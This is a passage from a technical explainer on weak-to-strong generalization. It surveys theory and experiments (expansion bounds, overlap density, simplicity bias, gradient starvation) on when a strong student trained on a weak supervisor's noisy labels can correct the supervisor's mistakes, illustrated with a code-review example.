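If α is below one half, an error on an unlabeled case forces more disagreement than a correct answer does. Low disagreement on the labeled cases is therefore evidence that the student is right on the unlabeled ones. Solving for u and allowing for non-robust cases gives the full bound:

error on unlabeled cases ≤ max(q, (w − cα) / [c(1 − 2α)]) + [1 + α / (1 − 2α)]ν

Here ν is the share of unlabeled cases on which the student isn't robust. The bound applies when w + ν is less than c(1 − q − α). With the numbers from the earlier example and a small q, the student is wrong on at most 8.3% of unlabeled cases.

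Requiring neighbors among the wrongly labeled cases makes the guarantee much stronger. Lang and colleagues also prove a version that requires only correctly labeled neighbors, but for the same numbers it allows an error of 31%. The extra requirement helps because it means some of the disagreement must come from corrections, so less of it can come from errors.

The supervisor's coverage doesn't appear in either formula, but it can still affect the result. Labeling more cases gives each unlabeled case more chances to have a labeled neighbor. If the extra labels are less accurate, though, α rises. Lang and colleagues report no consistent tradeoff between coverage and performance in practice.

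### Independent views as a special case

Blum and Mitchell's result follows from defining two cases as neighbors when they have the same value of x2, the only view the student sees. The student therefore always gives neighbors the same answer, which makes it fully robust.

When the views are conditionally independent, the supervisor's answer is unrelated to x2 once we know the class. Any group of x2 values within a class therefore makes up the same share of the correctly labeled, wrongly labeled and unlabeled cases, so c = 1 and q = 0. With these values, the tighter correction bound and the bound for unlabeled cases both become (w − α) / (1 − 2α), which is the bound for independent views from the previous section. Independence corresponds to perfect expansion, and smaller values of c describe data in which the supervisor's mistakes are partly related to what the student sees.

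### Where the guarantee fails

Both bounds assume that the supervisor mislabels fewer than half of the labeled cases in every class. If it mislabels more than half of a class, fitting the weak labels favors the wrong answer for that class, and expansion spreads the error further. Rebalancing corrected a student in this position when the views were independent, but these bounds don't cover that case.

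The guarantee can also fail when the supervisor's mistakes are concentrated in one part of a class. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 harmful changes are obvious and 200 are subtle, and no obvious change neighbors a subtle one. The supervisor catches 784 obvious changes and 4 subtle ones, so it misses 212, well under half. The obvious changes make up 99.5% of those it caught, but their neighbors include at most 16 of the 212 it missed, so c is below 0.08.

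A student that rejects every obvious change and approves every subtle one is fully robust and disagrees with the supervisor on only 20 changes. It still misses 200, barely fewer than its supervisor. Too few correct labels reach the subtle changes, as with the second ring in the split graph. The theory lets us treat the two kinds as separate classes, but then the supervisor mislabels 98% of one of them.

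A third way to fail depends on the student. Lang and colleagues show that the correction bound's expansion condition can't hold if the set of possible students includes a perfect copy of the supervisor. A perfect copy gives different answers to a wrongly labeled case and its correctly labeled neighbor, so it isn't robust at either one. Among correctly labeled cases, it can be robust only at those with no wrongly labeled neighbors, and a group of such cases can't expand to the wrongly labeled ones.

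This need not exclude large neural networks, even though they are often flexible enough to memorize their training labels. The set of possible students can be limited to those that a particular training procedure would produce, and regularization or early stopping may keep a flexible model from becoming a perfect copy of its teacher. In the theory, a richer set of students involves a tradeoff, because it can reduce both c and the disagreement w. Lang and colleagues point out that experiments have also found that richer students work better on some problems and more restricted ones on others.

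### A test on movie reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on a standard collection of movie reviews, half positive and half negative. The supervisor labeled reviews by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appeared more often, and it labeled only 6% of them. The student was a linear classifier that used SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into lists of numbers reflecting its meaning.

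Paraphrases served as neighbors. For example, the supervisor labels a negative review positive if it calls watching the film "an incredible burden". A paraphrase that says "a horrible burden" gets the correct label. The researchers used language models to write such paraphrases, then estimated c from the groups of reviews that five trained students got right. These are the results for the reviews that the supervisor labeled:

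| True class | Supervisor's error (α) | Measured expansion (c) | Disagreement (w) | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The disagreement and the student's error are each the worst of the five training runs. On negative reviews, the bound implied that the student would correct many of the supervisor's mistakes, and the error fell from 0.11 to 0.04. On positive reviews, the bound was above the supervisor's error, so it guaranteed no improvement, and in the worst run the student did slightly worse than the supervisor. The student's average accuracy on positive reviews was 69.1%, slightly above the supervisor's 67.1%, but accuracy varied between runs by more than this difference.

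The student also generalized to the reviews without labels. In the worst runs, it misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, below the bounds of 37% and 33%. Across all the test reviews, it averaged 81.8% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels.

The direction of expansion also matters. Wei and colleagues' correction argument starts from wrongly labeled cases and requires them to have enough correctly labeled neighbors. In Lang and colleagues' version of that argument, c in this direction must exceed α/(1 − α). The measured c was 0.17 for the negative reviews, above their threshold of 0.12, but 0.32 for the positive reviews, below their threshold of 0.49, so the bound doesn't apply to the positive reviews.

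These calculated bounds aren't strict guarantees, because they leave out the term for non-robust cases and five trained students may not reveal the group that expands least. They also cover only one task and one pair of rules. Still, the theory correctly separated the class with clear correction from the class without it, which a bound based only on the supervisor's accuracy and coverage couldn't have done.

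What a student learns from weak labels depends heavily on its representation. Lang and colleagues used the same weak labels to train a simpler student, a classifier that sees only which words appear in a review. It was capable of learning the task, since it reached 84.9% accuracy when trained on true labels. When trained on the weak labels, it exactly matched the supervisor's accuracy on the reviews the supervisor had labeled and classified every other review as negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. It could fit the supervisor's labels perfectly, including the mistakes, by looking for two words.

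## How many examples must carry both easy and hard features?

Lang and colleagues' correction bound requires mislabeled cases to have correctly labeled neighbors, but it doesn't specify which cases those neighbors are. Shin and colleagues propose that they are the cases with both features, which share the hard feature with hard-only cases. The number of these cases a student needs depends on how many unreliable labels it learns from at the same time and how clearly the hard feature stands out from the rest of the case.

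### The assumptions

Shin and colleagues assume that each case splits into a block of easy features and a block of hard ones, with zeros in a block if the case lacks that kind of feature. They also assume that the supervisor uses only the easy block and errs far less often when an easy feature is present.

The third assumption compares the supervisor's error rate on easy-only and both-feature cases, ε₁, with its error rate on cases that have no easy feature, ε₂. Most cases with no easy feature are hard-only. Features in this model can be evidence for either label, unlike a deleted test, which can only be evidence of harm.

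If ε₂ is close to one half, the labels on hard-only cases carry almost no information about the hard feature, and easy-only cases don't contain it. Shin and colleagues conclude that the effective sample size for learning the hard feature is the number of both-feature cases. By this argument, a model would learn the hard feature about as well from 200 both-feature cases as from 100,000 cases that include those 200.

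### A worked example

Suppose the training data includes 100 cases with both the easy and hard features and 100 with only the hard feature. The supervisor labels 95% of the first group and 50% of the second correctly. Of the 200 labels on cases with the hard feature, 95 + 50 = 145 are correct, or 72.5%.

A student can learn from this, given enough cases in these proportions. If the hard feature looks the same in both groups, a student that uses only that feature can't predict which labels are wrong. The correct rule disagrees with 27.5% of the labels. A rule that is wrong on a tenth of the cases disagrees with 32%, and the correct rule with its answers reversed disagrees with 72.5%. So the student that disagrees least with its labels has learned the correct rule.

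*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes the general principle that random errors in the labels don't change which rules look better than others. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that some deep networks approach the best possible accuracy as data grows, if random errors affect fewer than half the labels in a two-class task.

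Random errors shrink the difference in how well the rules fit the labels, so the student needs more data to tell the rules apart. In a standard bound, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the share of wrong labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) credits this bound to Angluin. The table below uses it to show what happens as the both-feature group shrinks. The last two columns assume that 100 cases would be enough if every label were correct.

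| Both-feature cases per 100 hard-only cases | Correct labels among both groups | Total cases needed from both groups | Both-feature cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.5% | 490 | 250 |
| 50 | 65.0% | 1,100 | 370 |
| 25 | 59.0% | 3,100 | 620 |
| 10 | 54.1% | 15,000 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 52.1% | 54,000 | 2,600 |

In this example, the hard feature remains learnable however rare the both-feature cases become, because half the labels on hard-only cases are right, so wrong labels never outnumber correct ones overall. If the supervisor were slightly worse, and right on only 40% of hard-only cases, most labels would be wrong whenever there were 22 or fewer both-feature cases per 100 hard-only ones. More data would then teach the student the reverse of the correct rule. The example also assumes that the supervisor's mistakes on hard-only cases are random, whereas the code reviewer approves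 every hard-only change, so its mistakes on those cases are all approvals of changes it should have rejected.

### Why the share matters as well as the count

A student that ignored the hard-only cases would need about 120 both-feature cases in every row, so the last column of the table would be constant. But a student that learns from all the cases together also has to average out the unreliable labels. The number of both-feature cases it needs grows with the inverse of their share of the cases with the hard feature, and the total it needs grows with the inverse square of that share.

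Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern with handwritten digits. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, they added randomly labeled images to correctly labeled ones. Their network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels for every correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. However, their labels were wrong at random, and a real supervisor's errors may not be random.

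Rolnick and colleagues also found that the harm depends on what the badly labeled cases look like. In a test on photographs, adding randomly labeled images of pure static didn't reduce accuracy, but adding mislabeled photographs from the same collection did. Hard-only cases can't be as harmless as static, because they must resemble both-feature cases for the student to apply what it learned from one group to the other.

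Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, derive a similar dependence by analyzing the training process itself. Their supervisor is a linear network that can only guess on hard-only cases, and their student is a two-layer nonlinear network. Every case also contains random noise that the student can memorize instead of learning the features. When data is fairly scarce, the outcome depends on

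n × p²

where n is the number of training cases and p is the share that have both features. If this quantity is above a certain threshold, the student's error is close to zero. Below a similar threshold, the student is wrong on at least 12% as many cases as there are hard-only cases. The thresholds are lower when the hard feature is strong relative to the noise. Halving the both-feature share means that the student needs four times as many cases in total, including twice as many both-feature cases.

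The proof also requires both-feature cases to outnumber hard-only ones by some constant factor. The simulation by Oh and colleagues succeeded without meeting this condition, using 40% easy-only, 30% hard-only and 30% both-feature cases. About three quarters of the labels on cases with the hard feature were therefore correct, much as in the worked example. A student trained on 75 cases, about 23 of them both-feature, ended up close to the supervisor's accuracy of 85.1%, and one trained on 2,000 cases surpassed it.

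A student trained on 20,000 cases became almost perfect early in training, then lost accuracy. Oh and colleagues suggest that once the student fits the correct labels, the wrong labels on hard-only cases increasingly drive its updates, and it begins to unlearn the hard feature. Training therefore still needs to stop in time, even with plenty of both-feature cases.

They found a weaker version of the same pattern with real images. Each case was a pair of handwritten digits, both odd or both even, and the task was to tell which. The digits 4 to 9 were too faint for the supervisor to read easily. With 500 training cases, the student averaged 84.6% accuracy and the supervisor 86.1%. With 1,500, the student averaged 88.5% and the supervisor 86.4%, but with 2,500 the student was only 0.7 points ahead. These differences are small compared with the variation in the student's accuracy between runs,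 which was typically one to four points.

### What the theorem measures

Shin and colleagues' theorem adapts Lang and colleagues' correction bound to cases with only hard features. It assumes expansion at rate c from the correctly labeled cases with both features to the wrongly labeled hard-only cases, but it doesn't specify how many cases must have both features.

For a given true class, let w₁ be the share of correctly labeled both-feature cases on which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and ν the share of those cases at which the student isn't robust. Let w₂ be the share of hard-only cases on which the student and supervisor disagree. Then

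student's error on hard-only cases ≤ w₂ + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − w₁ − ν)

The bound requires ε₂ to be at most one half. It also requires the student to follow the supervisor on enough of the cases with both features, and to be robust on those cases.

The overlap affects the result through the last term. The part in parentheses is a lower limit on the share of correctly labeled both-feature cases that the student gets right and treats the same as their neighbors. Multiplying it by c gives the minimum share of the supervisor's mistakes on hard-only cases that the student must correct. This minimum replaces b in the earlier formula w + α(1 − 2b).

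Suppose the supervisor is wrong on half of the hard-only cases. A fully robust student gets every correctly labeled both-feature case right and disagrees with half of the hard-only labels. If c is 0.9, its error on hard-only cases is at most

0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.1

If c is 0.5, the bound is 50%, which is no better than the supervisor.

The share of both-feature cases doesn't appear in this formula. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) says the theorem proves that weak-to-strong generalization can be expressed as a function of overlap density, and Shin and colleagues describe it similarly. But c measures how well the two groups connect, and it could be the same whether 1% or 50% of the dataset has both features. More of these cases could help the student learn to label them correctly, which would lower w₁, but the theorem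 takes w₁ as given.

Shin and colleagues prove a second bound for hard-only cases on which the supervisor abstains. It requires expansion in the other direction, from these unlabeled cases to the correctly labeled both-feature ones. If groups of every size expand, the error of a fully robust student is at most w / [c(1 − ε₁)], where w is the fraction of all both-feature labels that the student disagrees with. When ε₁ is 5%, c is 0.9 and the student disagrees only with the supervisor's mistakes, the bound is 5.8%. It doesn't depend on ε₂, because the student has no bad hard-only labels to learn from.

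### Tests on 28 datasets

To test whether more overlap produces better students, Shin and colleagues (2025) needed to know which cases had both easy and hard features. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens*, they acknowledge that overlap density isn't directly observable, because these features are difficult to define. They therefore estimated it by treating cases on which the supervisor was unsure as hard-only, and the remaining cases most similar to those as having both.

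For 19 language datasets, the researchers used Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B, with eight billion, as the student. They trained only a linear probe on the student, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and left the model itself unchanged. They trained the supervisor on half of the training data and had it label the other half. From the half it labeled, they built training sets in which the estimated share of both-feature cases ranged from 0% to 100%.

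They repeated the test on nine datasets from WRENCH, a collection for studying weak supervision. Here the supervisor was Snorkel, a program that combines labels from several imperfect rules, and the student was a small neural network.

In general, students improved as the both-feature share rose, though the results varied by dataset. Shin and colleagues describe three regimes:

- **Low overlap:** The student does worse than its supervisor, because there are too few both-feature cases or the method for finding them is too inaccurate.
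- **Medium overlap:** The student matches its supervisor or does slightly better.
- **High overlap:** The student approaches the accuracy of the same model trained on true labels.

Shin and colleagues illustrate each regime with one language dataset and one WRENCH dataset. The counts below are averages over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Regime | Cases with weak labels | Estimated both-feature cases | Cases in each test training set |
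|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz | Low | 833 | 347 (42%) | 347 |
| CDR | Low | 4,215 | 1,108 (26%) | 1,108 |
| DREAM | Medium | 2,541 | 1,504 (59%) | 1,037 |
| IMDb | Medium | 10,000 | 4,485 (45%) | 2,469 |
| Amazon Polarity | High | 5,000 | 3,850 (77%) | 1,150 |
| Commercial | High | 32,065 | 23,077 (72%) | 8,988 |

Within each kind of test, the datasets in higher regimes have larger estimated shares of examples with both features, as the account predicts. But the regimes aren't an independent test of the account, because their definitions include how well the student does. If a student fails on a dataset that seems to have many examples with both features, the failure can always be explained by inaccurate detection of those examples. Detection was unstable on IMDb, where the estimated number of such examples had a standard deviation of 2,621 across runs, more than half its average.

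As the last column shows, raising the share can also mean discarding data. To vary the share from 0% to 100% without changing the size of the training set, the researchers could use only as many cases as the smaller group contained. On PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, they estimated that 663 of 5,000 cases had both features, so every training set had about 663 cases. A developer who wanted only both-feature cases would have to discard the other 87% of the data. When few cases have both features, the loss of data can outweigh the benefit of a higher share.

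The number of cases with both easy and hard features doesn't fully explain the regimes either. At 100% overlap, the student for CDR trained on about 1,108 such cases and the student for Amazon Polarity on about 1,150, yet they fell into opposite regimes. The tasks and the students differed, so a number that is enough in one setting may not be enough in another.

The improvement could also have a simpler cause, which is more accurate labels. The method classifies cases with doubtful labels as hard-only, so raising the both-feature share removes some of those cases from the training set. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage, the method put 499 cases in the easy-only group and 2,957 in the hard-only group. If the labels were as accurate as in the worked example, replacing all 3,456 with both-feature cases would increase the share of correct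 labels from about 56% to 95%. Students might do better with more accurate labels even if they learned nothing about hard features. Replacing the doubtful cases with confidently labeled easy-only cases would help separate the two explanations, but Shin and colleagues used only synthetic data to test the effect of adding easy-only cases.

They checked whether the pattern depends on neural networks. On the WRENCH datasets, they replaced the student with XGBoost, a decision-tree method, and found a noisier version of the same trend. They found a similar trend when they used a neural network to identify the examples with both easy and hard features and then trained XGBoost on those examples. This suggests that the estimated groups reflect something about the data and not only how one model represents it.

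The method must put every case in one group, which is an idealization. A supervisor may partly understand a feature, or recognize it only in its most obvious form, so there may be no clear boundary between hard-only and both-feature cases. Shin and colleagues call their account a simple version of what is probably a more complex mechanism, and they suggest extending it to several levels of difficulty.

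### A synthetic test with known features

The researchers used synthetic data, so they knew which features each case had. They generated cases with 20 easy and 20 hard features and set the hard ones to zero for the supervisor. The supervisor and the student were logistic regression models, which predict a label from a weighted sum of the features. They used 100 easy-only cases, 100 hard-only cases and a growing number of both-feature cases, adding five at a time.

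Most of the student's improvement over its supervisor came on hard-only test cases, where the supervisor was only guessing. On easy-only and both-feature cases, the student started out worse than its supervisor. It gradually approached the supervisor's accuracy on easy-only cases and eventually exceeded it on both-feature cases. Shin and colleagues attribute the poor start to wrong labels, though a model with 40 features would perform poorly with so few training cases even if every label were correct.

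The student in this test trained only on the both-feature cases, which grew to roughly 86 as the reported overlap rose to about 30%. Its training data therefore excluded the supervisor's unreliable labels on hard-only cases. The result supports the claim that both-feature cases can teach a hard feature, but it doesn't show how well they teach it when mixed with many hard-only cases.

In one further test, the student trained only on easy-only cases, and adding more of them didn't improve its accuracy on hard-only cases. In another, it trained only on hard-only cases, which didn't help either because the labels were too unreliable.

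The researchers also simulated errors in detection by replacing some of the both-feature training cases with other kinds. When they used hard-only cases, the student gained much less from the same amount of data, as expected from the worked example. Replacing a few with easy-only cases made little difference, but accuracy dropped significantly once these made up 30% or more of the training set. The labels on the easy-only cases were mostly correct, but the student learned to rely too heavily on the easy features.

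## Why would a student that sees the easy features learn the hard ones?

In co-training, the second classifier never sees the first classifier's view, so it has to use its own. But a strong student usually sees everything its supervisor sees, so it can reproduce the weak labels from the easy features alone. Shin and colleagues' student relied too heavily on those features when its training set included too many examples with only easy features.

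Suppose the code reviewer labels 1,000 changes and flags exactly those that delete a needed test.

| | Test deleted | No test deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | 100 changes, all flagged | 300 changes, none flagged |
| No hidden fault | 50 changes, all flagged | 550 changes, none flagged |

A student that can't see deletions can only compare the rows. The reviewer flagged 25% of the changes with a hidden fault and 8% of the others, so as this student learns to predict flags, it will rank changes with hidden faults as more suspicious. A student that sees deletions can compare the columns, where the flag rates are 100% and 0%. Deletions predict every flag, so looking for hidden faults doesn't improve this student's predictions.

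This student could learn about hidden faults from the 100 both-feature changes, but it can fit every label without doing so. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a medical case of the same problem. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to look for the drain and then do worse on patients who haven't been treated yet.

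Training a real network adjusts many weights at once and may still teach it a feature that the labels don't require. Whether it does depends on how features compete during training.

### How simple features crowd out complex ones

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong it can be, using datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. A single cutoff on the simple feature separated the two classes, while each complex feature required four cutoffs because the classes alternated in five bands.

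Shuffling a feature's values among the test cases removes its connection to the label, so a drop in performance shows that the trained network used that feature. In an experiment with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex features made no difference.

The same pattern appeared with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

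The networks could learn the complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the artificial data, networks trained on the same number of cases used the complex features and reached 100% accuracy. In another test, the networks still relied on the simple feature even though it could predict only 95% of labels and each complex feature could predict all of them. They scored about 95% on new cases.

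These datasets were built to expose the bias, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it is equally extreme elsewhere. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) derives a milder result for transformers, the networks behind language models. If the training loss curves much more steeply along directions that encode syntax than along those that encode meaning, most of each update goes to syntax, and the model still makes progress on meaning, but much more slowly.

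### Gradient starvation in a small example

One explanation for this competition is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to mean that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gives a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second.

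A student with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that every training case has both features, that the easy one has a value of 3 and the hard one a value of 1, and that both values are negative in cases of the opposite class. The student multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results to get a score, which it converts to a probability. Both weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to

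feature value × (1 − probability given to the correct label)

The easy weight therefore grows three times as fast as the hard one. Since the easy value is also three times as large, the easy feature contributes nine times as much to the score. When the student reaches 99% confidence, its score is 4.6, with 4.14 from the easy feature and 0.46 from the hard one. On a case with only the hard feature, the student is 61% confident. If it had trained to the same confidence without the easy feature, it would be 99% confident on that case.

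By then the term in parentheses has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so each training case changes the weights by only a fiftieth as much as it did at the start. Adding an equal number of easy-only cases makes the problem worse, because they increase only the easy weight. When the student reaches 99% confidence on the both-feature cases, its confidence on a hard-only case is about 56%.

This student still gets hard-only cases right, but only barely. A more complicated network can ignore the hard feature entirely, as Shah and colleagues' networks did. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When a small shift in the data let a straight line separate the classes, the network stopped using the points' vertical position. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer didn't change this.

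Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. With this change, the network in the example with the shifted points used both directions. They also proved that the penalty separates the learning of different features, but only for a simplified network that behaves like a linear model. The method relies on correct training labels, so it does not protect against a supervisor's mistakes.

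### Hard for the supervisor or hard for the student

In weak-to-strong training, a feature is hard if the supervisor can't use it. In research on simplicity bias, a feature is complex if the network being trained needs a complicated rule to use it. A feature can be hard without being complex. For example, a pretrained student may already represent hidden faults clearly, which could make a fault nearly as simple for it to use as a deleted test.

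Simplicity bias may then work in the developer's favor. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests that students correct some of a supervisor's mistakes because the intended rule is simpler for them than the supervisor's misunderstandings. It cites Burns and colleagues' finding that students did better after extra training on unlabeled text related to the task, which may have made the intended rule even simpler. A stronger simplicity bias isn't always harmful in ordinary training either. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP with a stronger bias did better on images unlike their training data.

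*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) offers a way to predict when a network will switch from a simple feature to a complex one. It treats learning as compression, which means minimizing the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut is wrong on 5% of labels and a more complex rule is never wrong but takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per case, so the complex rule gives the shorter total beyond about 3,500 cases. In the paper's experiments, neural networks switched between features in the predicted order.

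The code reviewer's labels never reach that point, however many there are, because checking for deleted tests already predicts all of them. Adding a check for the hidden fault would make the rule longer without improving its predictions. More data can favor the hard feature only if the easy feature leaves some weak labels unexplained and the hard feature helps explain them.

### A network that learns one feature and memorizes the rest

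Shah and colleagues' features differed in complexity, but a network can also miss a feature that is no harder than the one it learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, study what they call multi-view data. In images of cars, for example, the wheels and the headlights might each be enough to identify a car, though some photographs show only one of them. Their basic example has two such features for each class:

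- 80% of cases have both features.
- 10% have only the first.
- 10% have only the second.

A single network quickly picks up one feature for each class. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training cases, which then have almost no effect on the weights. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the other feature, so the network memorizes those cases by their random noise. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training cases and 90% on new ones.

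In this theory, the two features are equally easy to learn, so which one a network learns depends on its random starting weights. A group of independently trained networks therefore covers both features, and averaging their outputs nearly eliminates the errors. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that one network can learn both features if it trains on the group's averaged probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. Those probabilities differ slightly depending on which features a case contains, and a network that has learned only one feature can't match them.

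Their experiments on real images fit this account. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, single networks of one type averaged 71.7% accuracy. Ten of them together reached 76.9%, and a single network trained on the group's outputs reached 73.7%.

Neither remedy carries over easily to weak-to-strong training. If the easy feature is simpler for every student, all of them will learn it, and averaging them won't add the hard one. When Shah and colleagues combined ordinary networks, the combination still used none of the complex features. Probabilities from the supervisor don't help either, because they depend only on easy features.

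The leftover cases are also less useful to a weak-to-strong student. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, the 10% that a network memorizes have correct labels and would teach the second feature if there were enough of them. A weak-to-strong student that has learned the easy feature is left mostly with hard-only cases, which the supervisor labels unreliably.

### How a network can learn the hard feature anyway

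Oh and colleagues prove that a student can learn a hard feature from both-feature cases even though it sees the easy feature too. Each case in their model has three parts, two with signals and one with random noise. An easy-only case has two easy signals, a hard-only case has two hard ones, and a both-feature case has one of each.

The hard signal can appear in a positive or a negative form, and both indicate the same label. The linear supervisor can't use this signal because what it learns from one form cancels what it learns from the other, so it can only guess on hard-only cases. The student has many small detectors, called filters, that respond only to a positive match. Some filters learn the positive form and others learn the negative one, which makes the signal fairly simple for the student, unlike the banded features in Shah and colleagues' data.

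The outcome depends on how much data there is. Let n be the number of training cases, e the easy-only share and p the both-feature share. Let μ and ν be the strengths of the easy and hard signals, and let N be the total strength of the noise. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two regimes are:

- **Scarce data:** n(2e + p)μ² is well below N.
- **Abundant data:** npν² is well above N.

When data is scarce, the student fits each case mostly by memorizing its noise. This memorization, usually a bad sign, keeps the easy signal from ending learning early. The student becomes confident in all the training cases at a similar rate, so cases with both features keep strengthening the hard signal. If those cases are common enough, correct labels on the hard signal far outnumber wrong ones. If there are too few cases overall, the memorized noise overwhelms the hard signal and the student does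 poorly on new hard-only cases.

When data is abundant, the student learns both signals before it memorizes much noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early point in training, the student then gives the true answer for every training case, including those with wrong weak labels.

If training continues, the wrong labels gain influence. Suppose the student is 99% confident in the true answer. A correct label leaves an error of 0.01, while a wrong label leaves an error of 0.99, so one wrong label affects the weights as much as 99 correct ones. This would explain why accuracy fell late in Oh and colleagues' simulation while agreement with the weak labels kept rising, though they haven't proved that such a loss must happen.

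The required share of both-feature cases also depends on how strong the features are. Besides outnumbering hard-only cases, both-feature cases must make up a share of the data that exceeds a multiple of

σμ / ν²

where σ is the noise level in each direction. A stronger easy signal raises the requirement, and a stronger hard signal lowers it. The successful simulation didn't meet this condition either. Its both-feature share was 0.30, while this quantity was about 0.33 even before multiplying by a constant and a logarithmic factor, both of which increase it.

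These results show that simplicity bias doesn't always prevent a student from learning a hard feature, even when the easy feature has a clear advantage. But they depend on a supervisor whose mistakes are unusually easy to overcome. On hard-only cases, its mistakes fall equally on both classes and look random to a student that follows the hard feature, whereas the code reviewer's mistakes all count against the correct rule. Oh and colleagues' student also starts from random weights, while the students that Burns and colleagues had in mind have already learned a great deal.

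### When pretraining supplies the hard feature

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) assumes that the student knows the hard feature before it sees any weak labels. Its example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This takes logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, and vocabulary, which is easier to learn but specific to the language. The student already has the reasoning from pretraining and learns the vocabulary from the supervisor.

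In the mathematical version, the correct answer is the sum of two components, each depending on one direction in the data. The easy component has an overall upward or downward trend along its direction. The hard component has no such trend because, for example, it might rise equally on both sides of zero. A single training step can detect a trend, so a supervisor trained for one step from random weights finds the easy direction but misses the hard one.

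The student's initial weights already contain the exact hard direction. Moniri and Hassani prove that one training step on the supervisor's labels adds the easy direction and leaves the hard one in place. They warn that too much training on those labels can make the student forget the hard direction. The theorem covers only what the student's first layer represents, so it doesn't guarantee that the student's final answers use the hard feature correctly.

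*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes less about pretraining and follows the student through many steps. In this setup, the correct answer is a sum of several components, one for each task. Pretraining gives the student a small set of directions that includes the right one for each task, but doesn't identify which one is right. The supervisor is a small network that has already learned one task almost perfectly.

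Awano and Suzuki prove that the student can find the right direction with roughly s^(3/2) training cases, where s is the number of dimensions in the smaller set it has to search. The number of cases depends on the full dimension of the data only through logarithmic factors. The student also keeps what it has learned about the other tasks, provided those tasks occupy enough of its network or have small enough weights in the sum.

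In a simulation of two related tasks with d = 1,024 and s = 128, the relevant parts of the student matched the target direction with a score of about 0.95 out of 1 after 10,000 steps, and the parts for the other task were almost unchanged. By comparison, a student trained the ordinary way, on correct labels for cases drawn from all 1,024 dimensions, still hadn't learned the target task after 20 million steps, and its parts for the other task had drifted toward the target direction.

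The comparison favors the weak-to-strong student. Its training cases come almost entirely from the relevant 128 dimensions, and it transforms the supervisor's outputs in a way that makes the direction easier to find. The count of training cases also leaves out the data needed to train the supervisor. The proof requires the target component to be symmetric around zero and, like Moniri and Hassani's, covers what the student represents, not its final answers.

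| Work | What the student already knows | What it gets from the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Nothing | Both features, with the hard one learned from both-feature cases |
| Moniri and Hassani | The exact hard direction | The easy direction |
| Awano and Suzuki | A small set of directions for each task | The right direction for a task the supervisor has already learned |

Only Oh and colleagues show weak labels teaching a feature the supervisor can't use. In the two pretraining models, the student does better than its supervisor because it keeps abilities the supervisor never had. This may be closer to how large language models behave, but a student that represents hidden faults very well might still need to learn that they make a change harmful. It could fit the code reviewer's labels without learning this.

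### Hiding the easy feature

The most direct remedy is to give the student a separate view, as in co-training. The reviewer would see and label the whole change, while the student would see it with any test deletions removed. The student could then compare only the rows of the first table.

The flag rates in those rows, 25% and 8%, are both below one half, so the student would need rebalancing to avoid approving everything. The student would no longer recognize easy-only changes as harmful, but the developer could keep the reviewer to catch those.

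Shah and colleagues' experiments provide indirect evidence for this approach. When they removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones from the same amount of data. The evidence is indirect because they were checking whether the networks could learn the complex features, all of their labels were correct, and they knew exactly which part of each case to remove.

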